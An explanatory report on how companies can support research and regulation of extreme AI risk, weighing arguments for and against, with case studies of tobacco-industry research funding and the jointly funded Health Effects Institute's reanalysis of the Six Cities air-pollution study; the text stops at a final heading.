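# Companies and extreme AI risk: funding research, joining public debate and sharing experience with regulators

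## What companies can contribute, and the arguments for and against

Companies that build or depend on artificial intelligence (AI) can help outsiders study and govern its most serious dangers. They can fund research or lend it computing power, argue their views in public, and tell regulators what they have learned from running the technology. Tobacco firms, car makers and airlines did similar things in earlier decades, with very different results. People disagree about the practice because researchers and regulators are supposed to judge the same companies that help them.

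Extreme risks are possible harms on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI systems, or the collapse of vital systems such as power and food supply. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, use the related term "global catastrophic risk" for hazards "ruinous, or terminal, to the whole of humanity", including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Most harm from AI today, such as fraud or bad medical advice, is far less severe. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are the companies closest to the extreme risks.

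### The forms of help, and who can give it

A company supports outside research when it helps researchers it does not employ, in universities, non-profits or government bodies. It can give them money, computing power, data, staff time or access to models. For example, a cloud company might give a university group free computing time to find out why safety training fails in rarely used languages.

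Companies take part in public debate by publishing evidence and arguments that anyone can answer. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of AI risks that governments initiated at a summit in 2023. Sharing experience with regulators is more private, as when a developer tells a national cybersecurity agency how intruders used its model to break into a network.

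A company's internal safety work contributes to outside knowledge only when the company shares its methods or results. If Meta maps out how criminals might misuse a model before release but doesn't share the method or findings, that work protects the public only through Meta's own decisions. Marketing aims to sell a product, and lobbying seeks a particular decision, such as an exemption from a bill. A company that shares experience with officials leaves them free to draw a different conclusion. A single meeting can include both lobbying and sharing experience, which causes much of the dispute over companies' involvement.

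Businesses other than developers are also involved. In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, a study from the American research institute RAND, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) divide what business and civil society can do into three roles. They drew on published work, interviews with practitioners and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined situation.

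- Managing technical and operational risks falls to developers, cloud and infrastructure providers, and firms that use AI where mistakes are costly. They would keep a separate risk function, formal routes for passing a warning upwards, and a documented safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use.
- Shaping incentives falls to large buyers, investors, insurers and industry consortia, which can write safety criteria into purchasing and investment decisions.
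- Supporting social stability and public trust falls to employers, philanthropies, unions, professional bodies and community organisations, which can retrain workers and give credible information about risks and benefits.

One company can contribute in several ways. An insurer, for example, sees what goes wrong at many clients, and could pay for research on it or report the pattern to a regulator. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers in other industries have funded safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules, but that some have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. Chip makers also have a role. Nvidia is one of twelve companies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists as having published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones,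 in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), asks whether governments should tax advanced processors to pay for safety research.

*AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that buyers, auditors, investors and insurers can do a good deal without any new law, but that market forces alone do not protect society. The paper's own formula shows why. It values an AI project as the investor's expected return minus a penalty for how much that return might vary, which leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it.

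### The case for involving companies

The argument begins with an information asymmetry, in which AI developers know much more about their models than regulators or the public do. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that they keep much of this to themselves. Researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge of biology, so an auditor who cannot learn what was in the data cannot tell whether the developer took that precaution. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure that has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and because the companies use models internally that are more capable than any they sell.

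These arguments show that companies have something worth sharing, but not that they will share it, or share it accurately. A government could accept all of them and still decide to compel disclosure rather than request it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) is more hopeful. It uses cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation helps oversight and also lowers a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. If so, responsible developers benefit from being open. One way to check is to look at what companies disclose when no law requires it, especially whether they disclose bad news.

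Safety research is largely a public good. Once someone publishes a way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others, so the company that paid for the discovery gets only part of its value. Companies also have to pay for research up front. Trout lists both features among the reasons the frontier AI industry is likely to do too little safety research.

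The size of the potential loss makes matters worse. Suppose that a research programme costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of an accident that would do $2 trillion of damage by 0.1 percentage points, say from 1.0% to 0.9%. Society's expected gain is

0.001 × $2 trillion = $2 billion,

or twice the cost. Now let a company worth $500 billion decide whether to pay for the programme. However bad the accident, the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected gain is at most

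0.001 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion,

which is half the cost. A company that looked only at its own balance sheet would turn the programme down, and society would forgo a net gain of $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because no court can make it pay damages that exceed its assets.

The $0.5 billion is an upper limit, because it assumes that the accident would wipe the company out. Bengio and colleagues point out that victims may find it hard to trace a harm to any one design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application builders and users, so the company might lose less. The prospect of a government rescue would lower the figure further. But managers may also have non-financial reasons to prevent the accident, such as not wanting to live through it themselves.

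Companies can gain by funding research together. If four companies of this size each faced their own chance of such an accident, and the same programme helped them all equally, each would still gain at most $0.5 billion, but together they would gain up to $2 billion. They could cover the programme's $1 billion cost by paying $250 million each into a pooled fund, which would leave each company as much as $250 million better off. But a company would do better still by staying out, because the other three could pay about $333 million each and still come out ahead, while the fourth got its $0.5 billion for nothing. If all four reasoned this way, nobody would pay, but a compulsory levy would prevent any of them from opting out.

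Even when companies pool their money, a second gap remains. Together, the four companies would pay up to $2 billion for this kind of research, but it is worth about $8 billion to society because it makes four accidents less likely. A $5 billion project would be well worth doing for society, yet it would cost more than it is worth to the companies. A fund that companies base on their own losses will therefore tend to be too small even if they all join, and only a government levy based on the harm to the public could close the gap.

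Proposals for such arrangements have become more elaborate over time. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested agreements in which the leading laboratories commit a fixed percentage of profits or research hours to safety. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) would have the government insure developers against catastrophe and use the fees to top up research projects that several developers support, through a method called quadratic financing. In the usual version, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One company that gives $100 million gets no top-up, but four companies that give $25 million each produce (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = $400 million, of which $300 million is public money. This favours research that many developers want, but a company could exploit it by posing as several, so the proposal calls for defences against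 fraud and collusion. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not pay for the article, prefers a legal duty to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer that its policyholders own. A mutual of the few largest developers would carry all their losses, so it would have a reason, which no single member has, to pay for research.

One objection is that the market already rewards safety, because customers avoid dangerous products. Winter and Bullock accept in *Radical Optionality* that this has some merit, and a formal model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) partly supports it. Tsoy considers one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, but the provider may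 invest less than would be best for either the industry or the whole market, because the others do not fully compensate it for the benefit. However, Tsoy's analysis covers harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which at least annoy customers. Trout finds that market pressure does much less to prevent accidents whose victims never bought the product, and most victims of an extreme accident would not be customers.

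Estimates of how much to spend on this research are high but uncertain. Jones starts from the value US agencies place on preventing one death, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. The best level of spending then depends on the product of three quantities: how strongly the risk responds to money, how large the risk is, and how much the rest of a life is worth compared with a year's consumption. With values that Jones considers cautious, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of national output a year. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of them and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. No one has measured how far money reduces the risk, so Jones had to assume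 a range, and the results depend heavily on it.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the minimum at more than $310 billion a year for the United States and called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The claim that spending should be much higher is easier to believe than any exact percentage. The column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough count suggesting that the people working on AI safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Funders could provide better evidence by recording which projects led developers to change a model and what those projects cost.

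The remaining argument is that the best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft and put into effect. For example, some rules apply to a model according to how much computing power was used to train it, but developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers, which such a threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues, who give this example, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may fix the wrong rules in place if it acts early, or leave the public exposed if it waits for proof.

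Nathan and Hyams found widespread doubt about existing arrangements when they interviewed 16 people in and around the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, mostly before or early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster, and some saw more promise in standards, codes of conduct and the conditions that research funders can set. The sample is small and grew out of the researchers' own contacts, so it is a better guide to the range of opinion than to how common each view is. Similarly, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, report that comprehensive federal measures in the United States seemed unlikely within five to ten years. They think progress is more likely in the near term on disclosure programmes and safe harbours, which protect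 researchers from legal action or account bans when they test a system in good faith.

Companies can move faster than that. Several AI developers began to publish safety policies in September 2023, sixteen companies promised to do so in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, according to METR, twelve companies had published one. But companies have also contributed to government delay. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, recounts how companies fought regulation of general-purpose models in the European Union. A company can hardly cite a delay it helped to cause as a reason to rely on that company. Winter and Bullock argue that because a government needs years to build the capacity to govern AI, it should start before the most powerful systems arrive. Relying on companies in the meantime is compatible with this, provided that their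 help gives governments time and governments use it.

### The case against

Critics' first objection is that company funding can bias research even when everyone involved is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gathers evidence from other fields. Studies funded by drug and device makers report higher effectiveness, and reviewers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. Part of the explanation is industrial selection, the bias that arises when industry funds researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour it. Another part is the choice of subject. Coca-Cola paid for research on the link between inactivity and obesity, a real link that suited the company. An AI company could similarly fund excellent studies of how criminals misuse models, but none on whether its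 own training methods produce models that people cannot control.

Defenders of company funding can argue that it is still a small part of AI research funding. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences that had industry funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022, and that public and non-profit bodies remained the main supporters of AI research. This is limited reassurance, because an average across all AI research is weak evidence about a small field like extreme risk, and the figures leave out computing power and data. A stronger defence is arm's-length funding, in which the payer does not choose the projects, oversee the work or control publication. Testing that defence would require comparing what company-funded and other researchers conclude about the same question, identifying the questions that company-funded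 researchers never take up, and having honest disclosure of who is funded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand recipients of funding or fellowships on Meta's research blog, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's money. The comparison is crude because it sets people against papers, but it suggests that many ties go unreported.

Dependence worries critics at least as much as bias. A laboratory that needs a company's model for its next study has a reason to be careful about what it writes in this one. Regulators can become dependent too, and the result can be regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how this can happen without any ill will from the government. Policymakers know that they do not understand the technology,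 so they turn to people who do, and those people work for the dominant companies. The imbalance of resources is large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US public spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. It also finds that industry's share of the witnesses who testify on AI has nearly tripled, from 13% to 37%, while academia's has fallen to 15%.

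Wei and colleagues, however, count industry influence as capture only if it brings about a policy outcome against the public interest. They consider influence desirable when it gives officials a clearer view of the technology. In early 2024 they interviewed AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most did not think that industry had captured American AI policy at that time. The experts feared weak or absent regulation more than the older pattern in which large firms use strict rules to keep small ones out. They named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and the capture of academics in 10.

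The natural remedy for dependence on companies is to give regulators and universities their own staff and money, as Wei and colleagues recommend, so that company information becomes one source among several. This would be expensive, and they would still need access to the models. The dependence is tolerable if researchers publish results that embarrass a company and keep their access. If nobody ever publishes such results, an outsider cannot tell whether the products are safe or the researchers are cautious without looking at drafts, contracts and abandoned projects.

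The third objection is that voluntary help may take the place of binding rules, because governments may see less need to act when companies seem to be handling the problem. Binding rules can apply to every company, and companies can't drop them as they can a promise that becomes expensive to keep. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 instances that matched 27 known patterns, and among the most common were claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Articles about intense bargaining will naturally contain many such claims, so the count shows that companies and their allies use these arguments, but not that the arguments changed any law.

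Voluntary practice can also lead to law, because legislators find it easier to require what some companies already do. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of the companies' voluntary risk management into legal requirements. Whether companies' help replaces rules or leads to them can be judged case by case, by checking whether binding rules came sooner or later than in comparable industries and whether the companies supported or fought a bill that would have made their own promises compulsory. A law that copies company practice may also copy its gaps, so the content of the rules matters as well as their timing.

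The last objection is that working with respected scholars improves a company's reputation, whatever the work achieves. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use "performative collaboration" for joint projects that put a company's practical aims ahead of good research, and compare these projects to the small environmental gestures that polluters advertise. Such a project can reduce political pressure on the company even if it produces little of substance.

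Much depends on who controls the result. The companies that reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* could comment on the draft, but the independent writers had full discretion over the content, and it is hard to see what unearned credit a company gains from reviewing a text it could not change. At the other extreme, a company approves the research design and prepares the data. If the parties publish their agreement, its terms will usually show how much control the company has, and the company's later conduct shows whether it changed anything because of the findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to enforce disclosure of past funding and special access, require independent ethical review of company experiments on people, and ask whether company scientists saw the results before committing to publish them. They do not ask for an absolute firewall between industry and universities,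 since some data can be obtained only by working with companies.

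## Tobacco: research funding that delayed regulation

American cigarette makers paid outside scientists to study smoking and health from 1954 until 1998. Lawsuits in the 1990s made the companies' internal documents public, so historians and judges could compare what the companies said publicly with what they knew. This makes the case unusually good evidence of how company funding can go wrong, though it is an extreme case because a court found fraud.

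### The industry's research committee

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's most widely circulated publication, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Six months later, doctors at Sloan-Kettering Memorial Hospital completed a study in which mice painted with cigarette tar developed malignant tumours. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes the press frenzy that followed and the industry's decision to "fight science with science".

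The presidents of five tobacco companies (Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco) met in December 1953 and hired a public relations firm. Its head, John Hill, persuaded them that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The presidents also agreed that no company would present its cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, which weakened the commercial reason to look for a safer cigarette.

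On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said they did not believe their products injured health, and they promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" by scientists of unimpeachable integrity. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court half a century later, points out that the companies had already documented many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke when the advertisement appeared.

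The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, was supposed to keep the promise. A respected geneticist, C. C. Little, ran it, and a scientific advisory board reviewed applications for its ordinary grants, so it looked much like a public funding agency from outside. But it also did public relations, and in its first year it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that played up favourable research and cast doubt on the rest.

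The council also paid for "special projects", which company lawyers steered without going through the advisory board. In *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), the D.C. Circuit summarised trial evidence that these projects were meant to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for use in court. Company representatives then cited the findings as disinterested research, without mentioning who had paid.

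The industry called the link between smoking and cancer an "open question", which was not absurd in the mid-1950s. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006), the judgment in the federal government's case against the industry, dates the scientific consensus that smoking causes disease to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But the companies privately accepted the growing evidence before then, and they kept calling the question open for about thirty years afterwards.

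After a nine-month trial with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken a federal racketeering law by deceiving smokers for decades. As part of the scheme, they suppressed research to keep the public from learning of the dangers and to avoid liability. Kessler singled out the lawyers, who told scientists which research to do and which to avoid, vetted papers, and often hid the industry's ties to the witnesses it paid. She rejected the government's claim that the companies had deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The companies appealed on legal grounds but did not dispute any of her findings of fact. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment but ordered the council and another trade body dismissed from the case.

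A 1998 settlement between the companies and most of the states had already dissolved the council, along with the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three companies had set up in 1988 to fund work on second-hand smoke and related subjects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from recreating the "form or function" of either body and made them publish their documents online. It did not take away their profits, because an earlier appeal ruling allowed only remedies that prevent future violations.

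The practice continued after the two bodies closed. In 2000 Philip Morris started a programme to fund outside scientists, which spent about $200 million over eight years on some 470 proposals. Three of the six members of its advisory board had ties to the dissolved indoor air centre.

### How true results can mislead

Much of this history involves lying, which most people already know to look for. The more useful lesson for other industries is that a funder can achieve a great deal without lying.

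A funder can start to influence research by choosing the questions. If it pays for work on the biology of tumours but not for studies of whether smokers who quit live longer, it may get excellent science that does nothing to hurt sales. It can also fund research on other causes of the same harm. The tobacco committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His finding mattered a great deal to people who worked with asbestos, but it also gave cigarette makers something else to blame when a smoker fell ill. The indoor air centre likewise funded research on diet as a cause of lung cancer.

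Industrial selection is harder to notice. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017), which named it, discusses a class of drugs meant to prevent deaths from heart disease. Some researchers tested whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and found that they did. Others counted deaths, and later found that the drugs made death substantially more likely. Manufacturers had funded the first group but not the second. No researcher had to change a method or a conclusion, because the funding let the first group publish more, run bigger studies and train more students, who then used the same methods.

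A funder can also leave the research alone and choose only which results people hear about. Suppose that scientists match each smoker with a similar non-smoker and record which of the two falls ill first, and that in truth the smoker does so with probability 0.6. A study of 10 pairs will sometimes point the wrong way by luck. The chance that the smoker falls ill first in fewer than five pairs is

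P(X < 5) = Σ C(10, i) × 0.6^i × 0.4^(10 − i), summed over i = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.17,

where X is the number of such pairs and C(10, i) is the number of ways to pick i pairs out of 10. For a study of 100 pairs, the chance of fewer than 50 is only about 0.02.

Suppose that scientists have 1,000 pairs to study in total. If they run 100 studies of 10 pairs each, about 17 will seem to show that smoking is harmless or even protective. A company could circulate only those 17. They would all be competent and honestly reported, but the smoker would have fallen ill first in just 36% of their pairs on average. If the scientists instead run 10 studies of 100 pairs each, the company will most likely have no such studies to circulate.

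These studies can mislead even a careful reader. A legislator might think it equally likely that smokers fall ill first in 60% of pairs, which is the true figure, or in only 40%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on evidence, each pair in which the smoker falls ill first multiplies the odds of the 60% hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each of the other pairs divides them by 1.5. A study in which the smoker falls ill first in four of ten pairs therefore multiplies the odds by 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44. Three such studies lower the legislator's confidence in the true hypothesis from 50% to about 8%.

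Hearing from scientists directly helps legislators, but they may need to hear from many. An average study of 10 pairs comes out six to four and cancels one that comes out four to six. Some of the 17 misleading studies are worse than four to six, so it takes about 24 average studies to cancel them all. A legislator who hears about the 17 from the company will tend to drift towards the wrong answer if they also hear from 10 of the 100 scientists, but will tend to get it right if they hear from 50. If each study had 100 pairs, one average result would outweigh all the misleading ones that 100 scientists are likely to produce.

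Weatherall and colleagues simulated a fuller version of this. Their scientists run experiments, share results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers start out sceptical of the true theory and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the results that favour the false theory. Over a wide range of settings, the policymakers became nearly certain of the false theory even as the scientists became nearly certain of the true one. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number, because the extra scientists produced more results that were misleading by chance, which the propagandist could pass on.

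They also let the propagandist run its own experiments and publish only the helpful ones. It did best by splitting its money into the smallest possible studies. In the example above, a company could run 1,000 studies of one pair each and publish only the 400 or so in which the non-smoker fell ill first, so no published study would show a smoker falling ill first. But circulating other people's results was often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect. Journalists can do some of the same damage by accident. When the simulated journalists always reported one result from each side, policymakers approached the truth more slowly than when the journalists picked results at random.

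Holman and Bruner had earlier modelled a company that shares biased data with the scientists themselves. In their model, scientists do better if they share results widely with each other, and they can sometimes spot the biased source because its statistics do not match everyone else's.

The policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' model take each result at face value and never ask why it reached them. They can also count a result twice if they hear it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the modellers removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the pattern stayed much the same. A legislator who knew how a company picked its studies could discount them, but the tobacco companies hid how they did this.

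None of this shows how much of the real delay in regulation came from research funding. Smoking was common, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry gave generously to politicians. Landman and Glantz (2009) attribute a two-and-a-half-year delay in the US Environmental Protection Agency's assessment of second-hand smoke to political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris designed. A 1989 planning document described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* indicates that tobacco companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work, but promoted them to head off binding rules and improve their access to governments. Research funding was one part of a larger effort, and the models make it plausible that it was an important part.

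### The statistical evidence on sponsorship

*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Trained assessors rated the quality of each review without knowing who had written it or what hypotheses the study was testing. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Industry ties were the only factor that predicted a review's conclusion in an analysis that also included quality, peer review, topic and year of publication.

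In medicine the effect is smaller but the evidence is much broader. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, combined results from 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results on effectiveness (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51).

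Defenders of industry funding correctly point out that much of the funded work was sound, and that an association across many studies does not show that any one of them is distorted. If 50 of every 100 independent drug trials favour the treatment, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do, and 50 of those 64 would be expected without a sponsor. Rejecting every favourable sponsored trial would therefore mean rejecting mostly good ones. Some of the gap also has an innocent explanation, since companies tend to pay for trials of products they already have reason to think will work.

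Lundh and colleagues also checked the quality of the studies. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual measures and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. This supports the claim that funded work is often sound, but it also suggests that bias is hard to catch by inspecting studies one at a time. If the methods look sound and the results still favour the sponsor, the cause is probably something the usual checks miss, such as which treatments the researchers compared or which trials went unpublished. Sponsorship may also affect the write-up, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in others.

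The passive-smoking reviews are harder to explain innocently, because they all summarised the same kind of evidence. Still, the industry may have changed no one's mind and only paid people who already doubted the harm. Either way, a legislator who counted opinions would have seen what looked like a live controversy. Of the 106 reviews, 39 (37%) found no harm, compared with 13% of those without industry links. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that industrial selection can succeed merely by convincing regulators that scientists still disagree.

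So the reply defends individual scientists better than a funding programme. Hueper's work on asbestos was good research, and it still helped the cigarette makers. To judge the programme, an outsider would need to know which projects the funder turned down, which results it left unpublished and how it used the published ones.

At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Protection of Research Integrity* (2023), Nicholas Chartres of the University of California, San Francisco said that disclosing funding is essential for measuring possible influence but does not protect the science from it. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* reports that some journals go further and refuse work paid for by the tobacco industry, including *PLOS Medicine* since 2010 and the *BMJ* since 2013. Another approach is arm's-length funding, used for an institute that American car makers and their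 regulator pay for jointly.

Such arm's-length rules would have prevented the lawyers' special projects, but they would not have stopped the companies from circulating only the results they liked, since that requires no control over the research. To address this, Weatherall and colleagues suggest that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists pool small studies before publishing them. Either approach would leave fewer chance results to pick from.

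## Car makers and air pollution: research paid for jointly with the regulator

American vehicle makers and their regulator, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), have jointly funded research on air pollution since 1980. The money goes to the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston that funds university scientists and operates independently of both. Its rules prevent much of what went wrong when tobacco companies funded research, but they work only while both the vehicle makers and the EPA keep funding the institute.

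In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to make vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA were on poor terms, and neither trusted the other's studies. *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, a talk Greenbaum (2022) gave as the institute's president, called the result "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. In 1978 and 1979 the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives agreed to try another approach, and the institute opened in 1980. The legal duty probably made agreement easier, because the companies had to pay for health research anyway and had reason to prefer research that the regulator would believe.

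### How the rules work

The EPA and the motor industry are meant to provide equal shares of the institute's core funding. An institute funded only by car makers would have a reason not to upset them, as the Council for Tobacco Research had with cigarette makers. Because the EPA and the industry want different things, an institute that skewed a result to please one would risk losing the other's money. Both must also accept the board's members, so neither can later complain that the other filled the board with its allies.

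The sponsors have no further say over appointments, and the board appoints two scientific committees without consulting them. A research committee picks projects by open competition, and nobody on it may work for the EPA or the core industry funders. This prevents anything like the tobacco lawyers' special projects. A separate review committee, which has no part in choosing or running the studies, examines the finished work with help from outside reviewers. The separation helps because people who picked a project may go easy on it when it disappoints.

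Researchers can publish in journals without the institute's approval. They must also write a final report on every analysis they ran, and the institute publishes it with the review committee's commentary, whether the findings are positive or negative. This prevents sponsors from suppressing results and researchers from reporting only the analyses that worked. Sponsors can still quote selectively. Greenbaum told the workshop recorded by the National Academies that regulators had quoted only part of a study's conclusions and that industry advocates had left out the caveats. The institute writes to both groups to correct such errors, and anyone who doubts a quotation can check it against the full report.

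The Health Effects Institute can see all the data behind a study, and it expects researchers to make their data available to others. Otherwise, people may have to settle a dispute over a surprising result by deciding whom to believe. Openness has also embarrassed the institute. In 2002 scientists at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model used in most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including a large study the institute had paid for. The institute published revised analyses.

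The institute takes no position on policy. If it called for a stricter limit on exhaust, people could read its later findings as a defence of that position.

Most of this description comes from the institute itself, so its results are a better test of its independence. It has published findings both welcome and unwelcome to industry, which an institute that served either sponsor would have been unlikely to do. In one experiment, researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found few effects on the heart and circulation. Three other teams studied low levels of fine particles in 68 million Americans, 8 million Canadians and 25 million Europeans, and found links with ill health.

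### Rechecking the Six Cities study

The hardest test came from a Harvard study of fine particles, which the institute had not funded. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, and many come from burning fuel. The researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. A second team used American Cancer Society records on 552,138 adults, and in 1995 reported a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities. The EPA relied partly on both studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997.

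Industry, members of Congress and some scientists wanted to see the raw data. Critics suspected that smoking or lack of exercise explained some of the deaths, or that a few years of pollution readings were a poor measure of lifetime exposure. Harvard refused to release the data because it had promised the participants confidentiality. *Prevailing winds*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes protesters in Washington handing out fliers that accused the university of hiding "secret" data.

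In April 1997 a Harvard dean asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis, and the American Cancer Society later did the same. Both offered full access to their data. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the arrangements. The institute's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies but allowed critics, and two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about the evidence. An advisory board included people from General Motors, Mobil, the American Lung Association and the EPA. Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis, and the panel recommended a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

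A written agreement in March 1998 let Krewski's team use the original data in a secure computing facility and required the team to return or destroy its copies at the end. The original researchers kept ownership of the data. They answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they did none of the reanalysis.

An audit team first compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the files the researchers had analysed. It found that a programming fault had lost about 1% of the follow-up time in the Six Cities study, and that the American Cancer Society analysis had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. None of this changed the results much, though putting the missing women back slightly raised the estimated risks. The original database of Six Cities pollution readings no longer existed, and nobody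 had kept the raw readings for the American Cancer Society study, so these could not be checked. Krewski's team instead built its own pollution dataset from government records, which gave essentially the same results.

The team then repeated the original calculations. A relative risk of 1.28 means that the death rate is 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

| Study | Gap in fine particles between most and least polluted city | Original relative risk | Relative risk in the reanalysis |
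|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 µg/m³ | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 µg/m³ | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The two studies agree less well than the table suggests, because the second had a wider pollution gap and still found a smaller effect. The statistical model assumes that each extra microgram per cubic metre (µg/m³) multiplies the death rate by the same factor, so both results can be rescaled to a gap of 10 µg/m³:

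Six Cities: 1.28^(10/18.6) ≈ 1.14

American Cancer Society: 1.18^(10/24.5) ≈ 1.07

On this scale, the larger study implies an effect half as large as the smaller study does. The reanalysis showed that both teams had calculated their results correctly, but it did not settle how dangerous the particles were.

The second half of the project looked for other explanations. Krewski's team added factors that the original researchers left out, such as exercise and marital status, and devised two new measures of how dirty or hazardous people's jobs were. These additions barely changed the overall link with deaths, but other adjustments weakened it. When the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years of the Six Cities study, the relative risk dropped from 1.32 (under the method used for this test) to 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.32. In the American Cancer Society data,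 the link weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, or for similarities between neighbouring cities. The effect also seemed stronger among people who had not finished high school.

The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be causing the deaths. The link between pollution and deaths remained after closer study, contrary to what critics had predicted, but they had good reason to ask how large it was and what else contributed to it.

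### What happened to the standard

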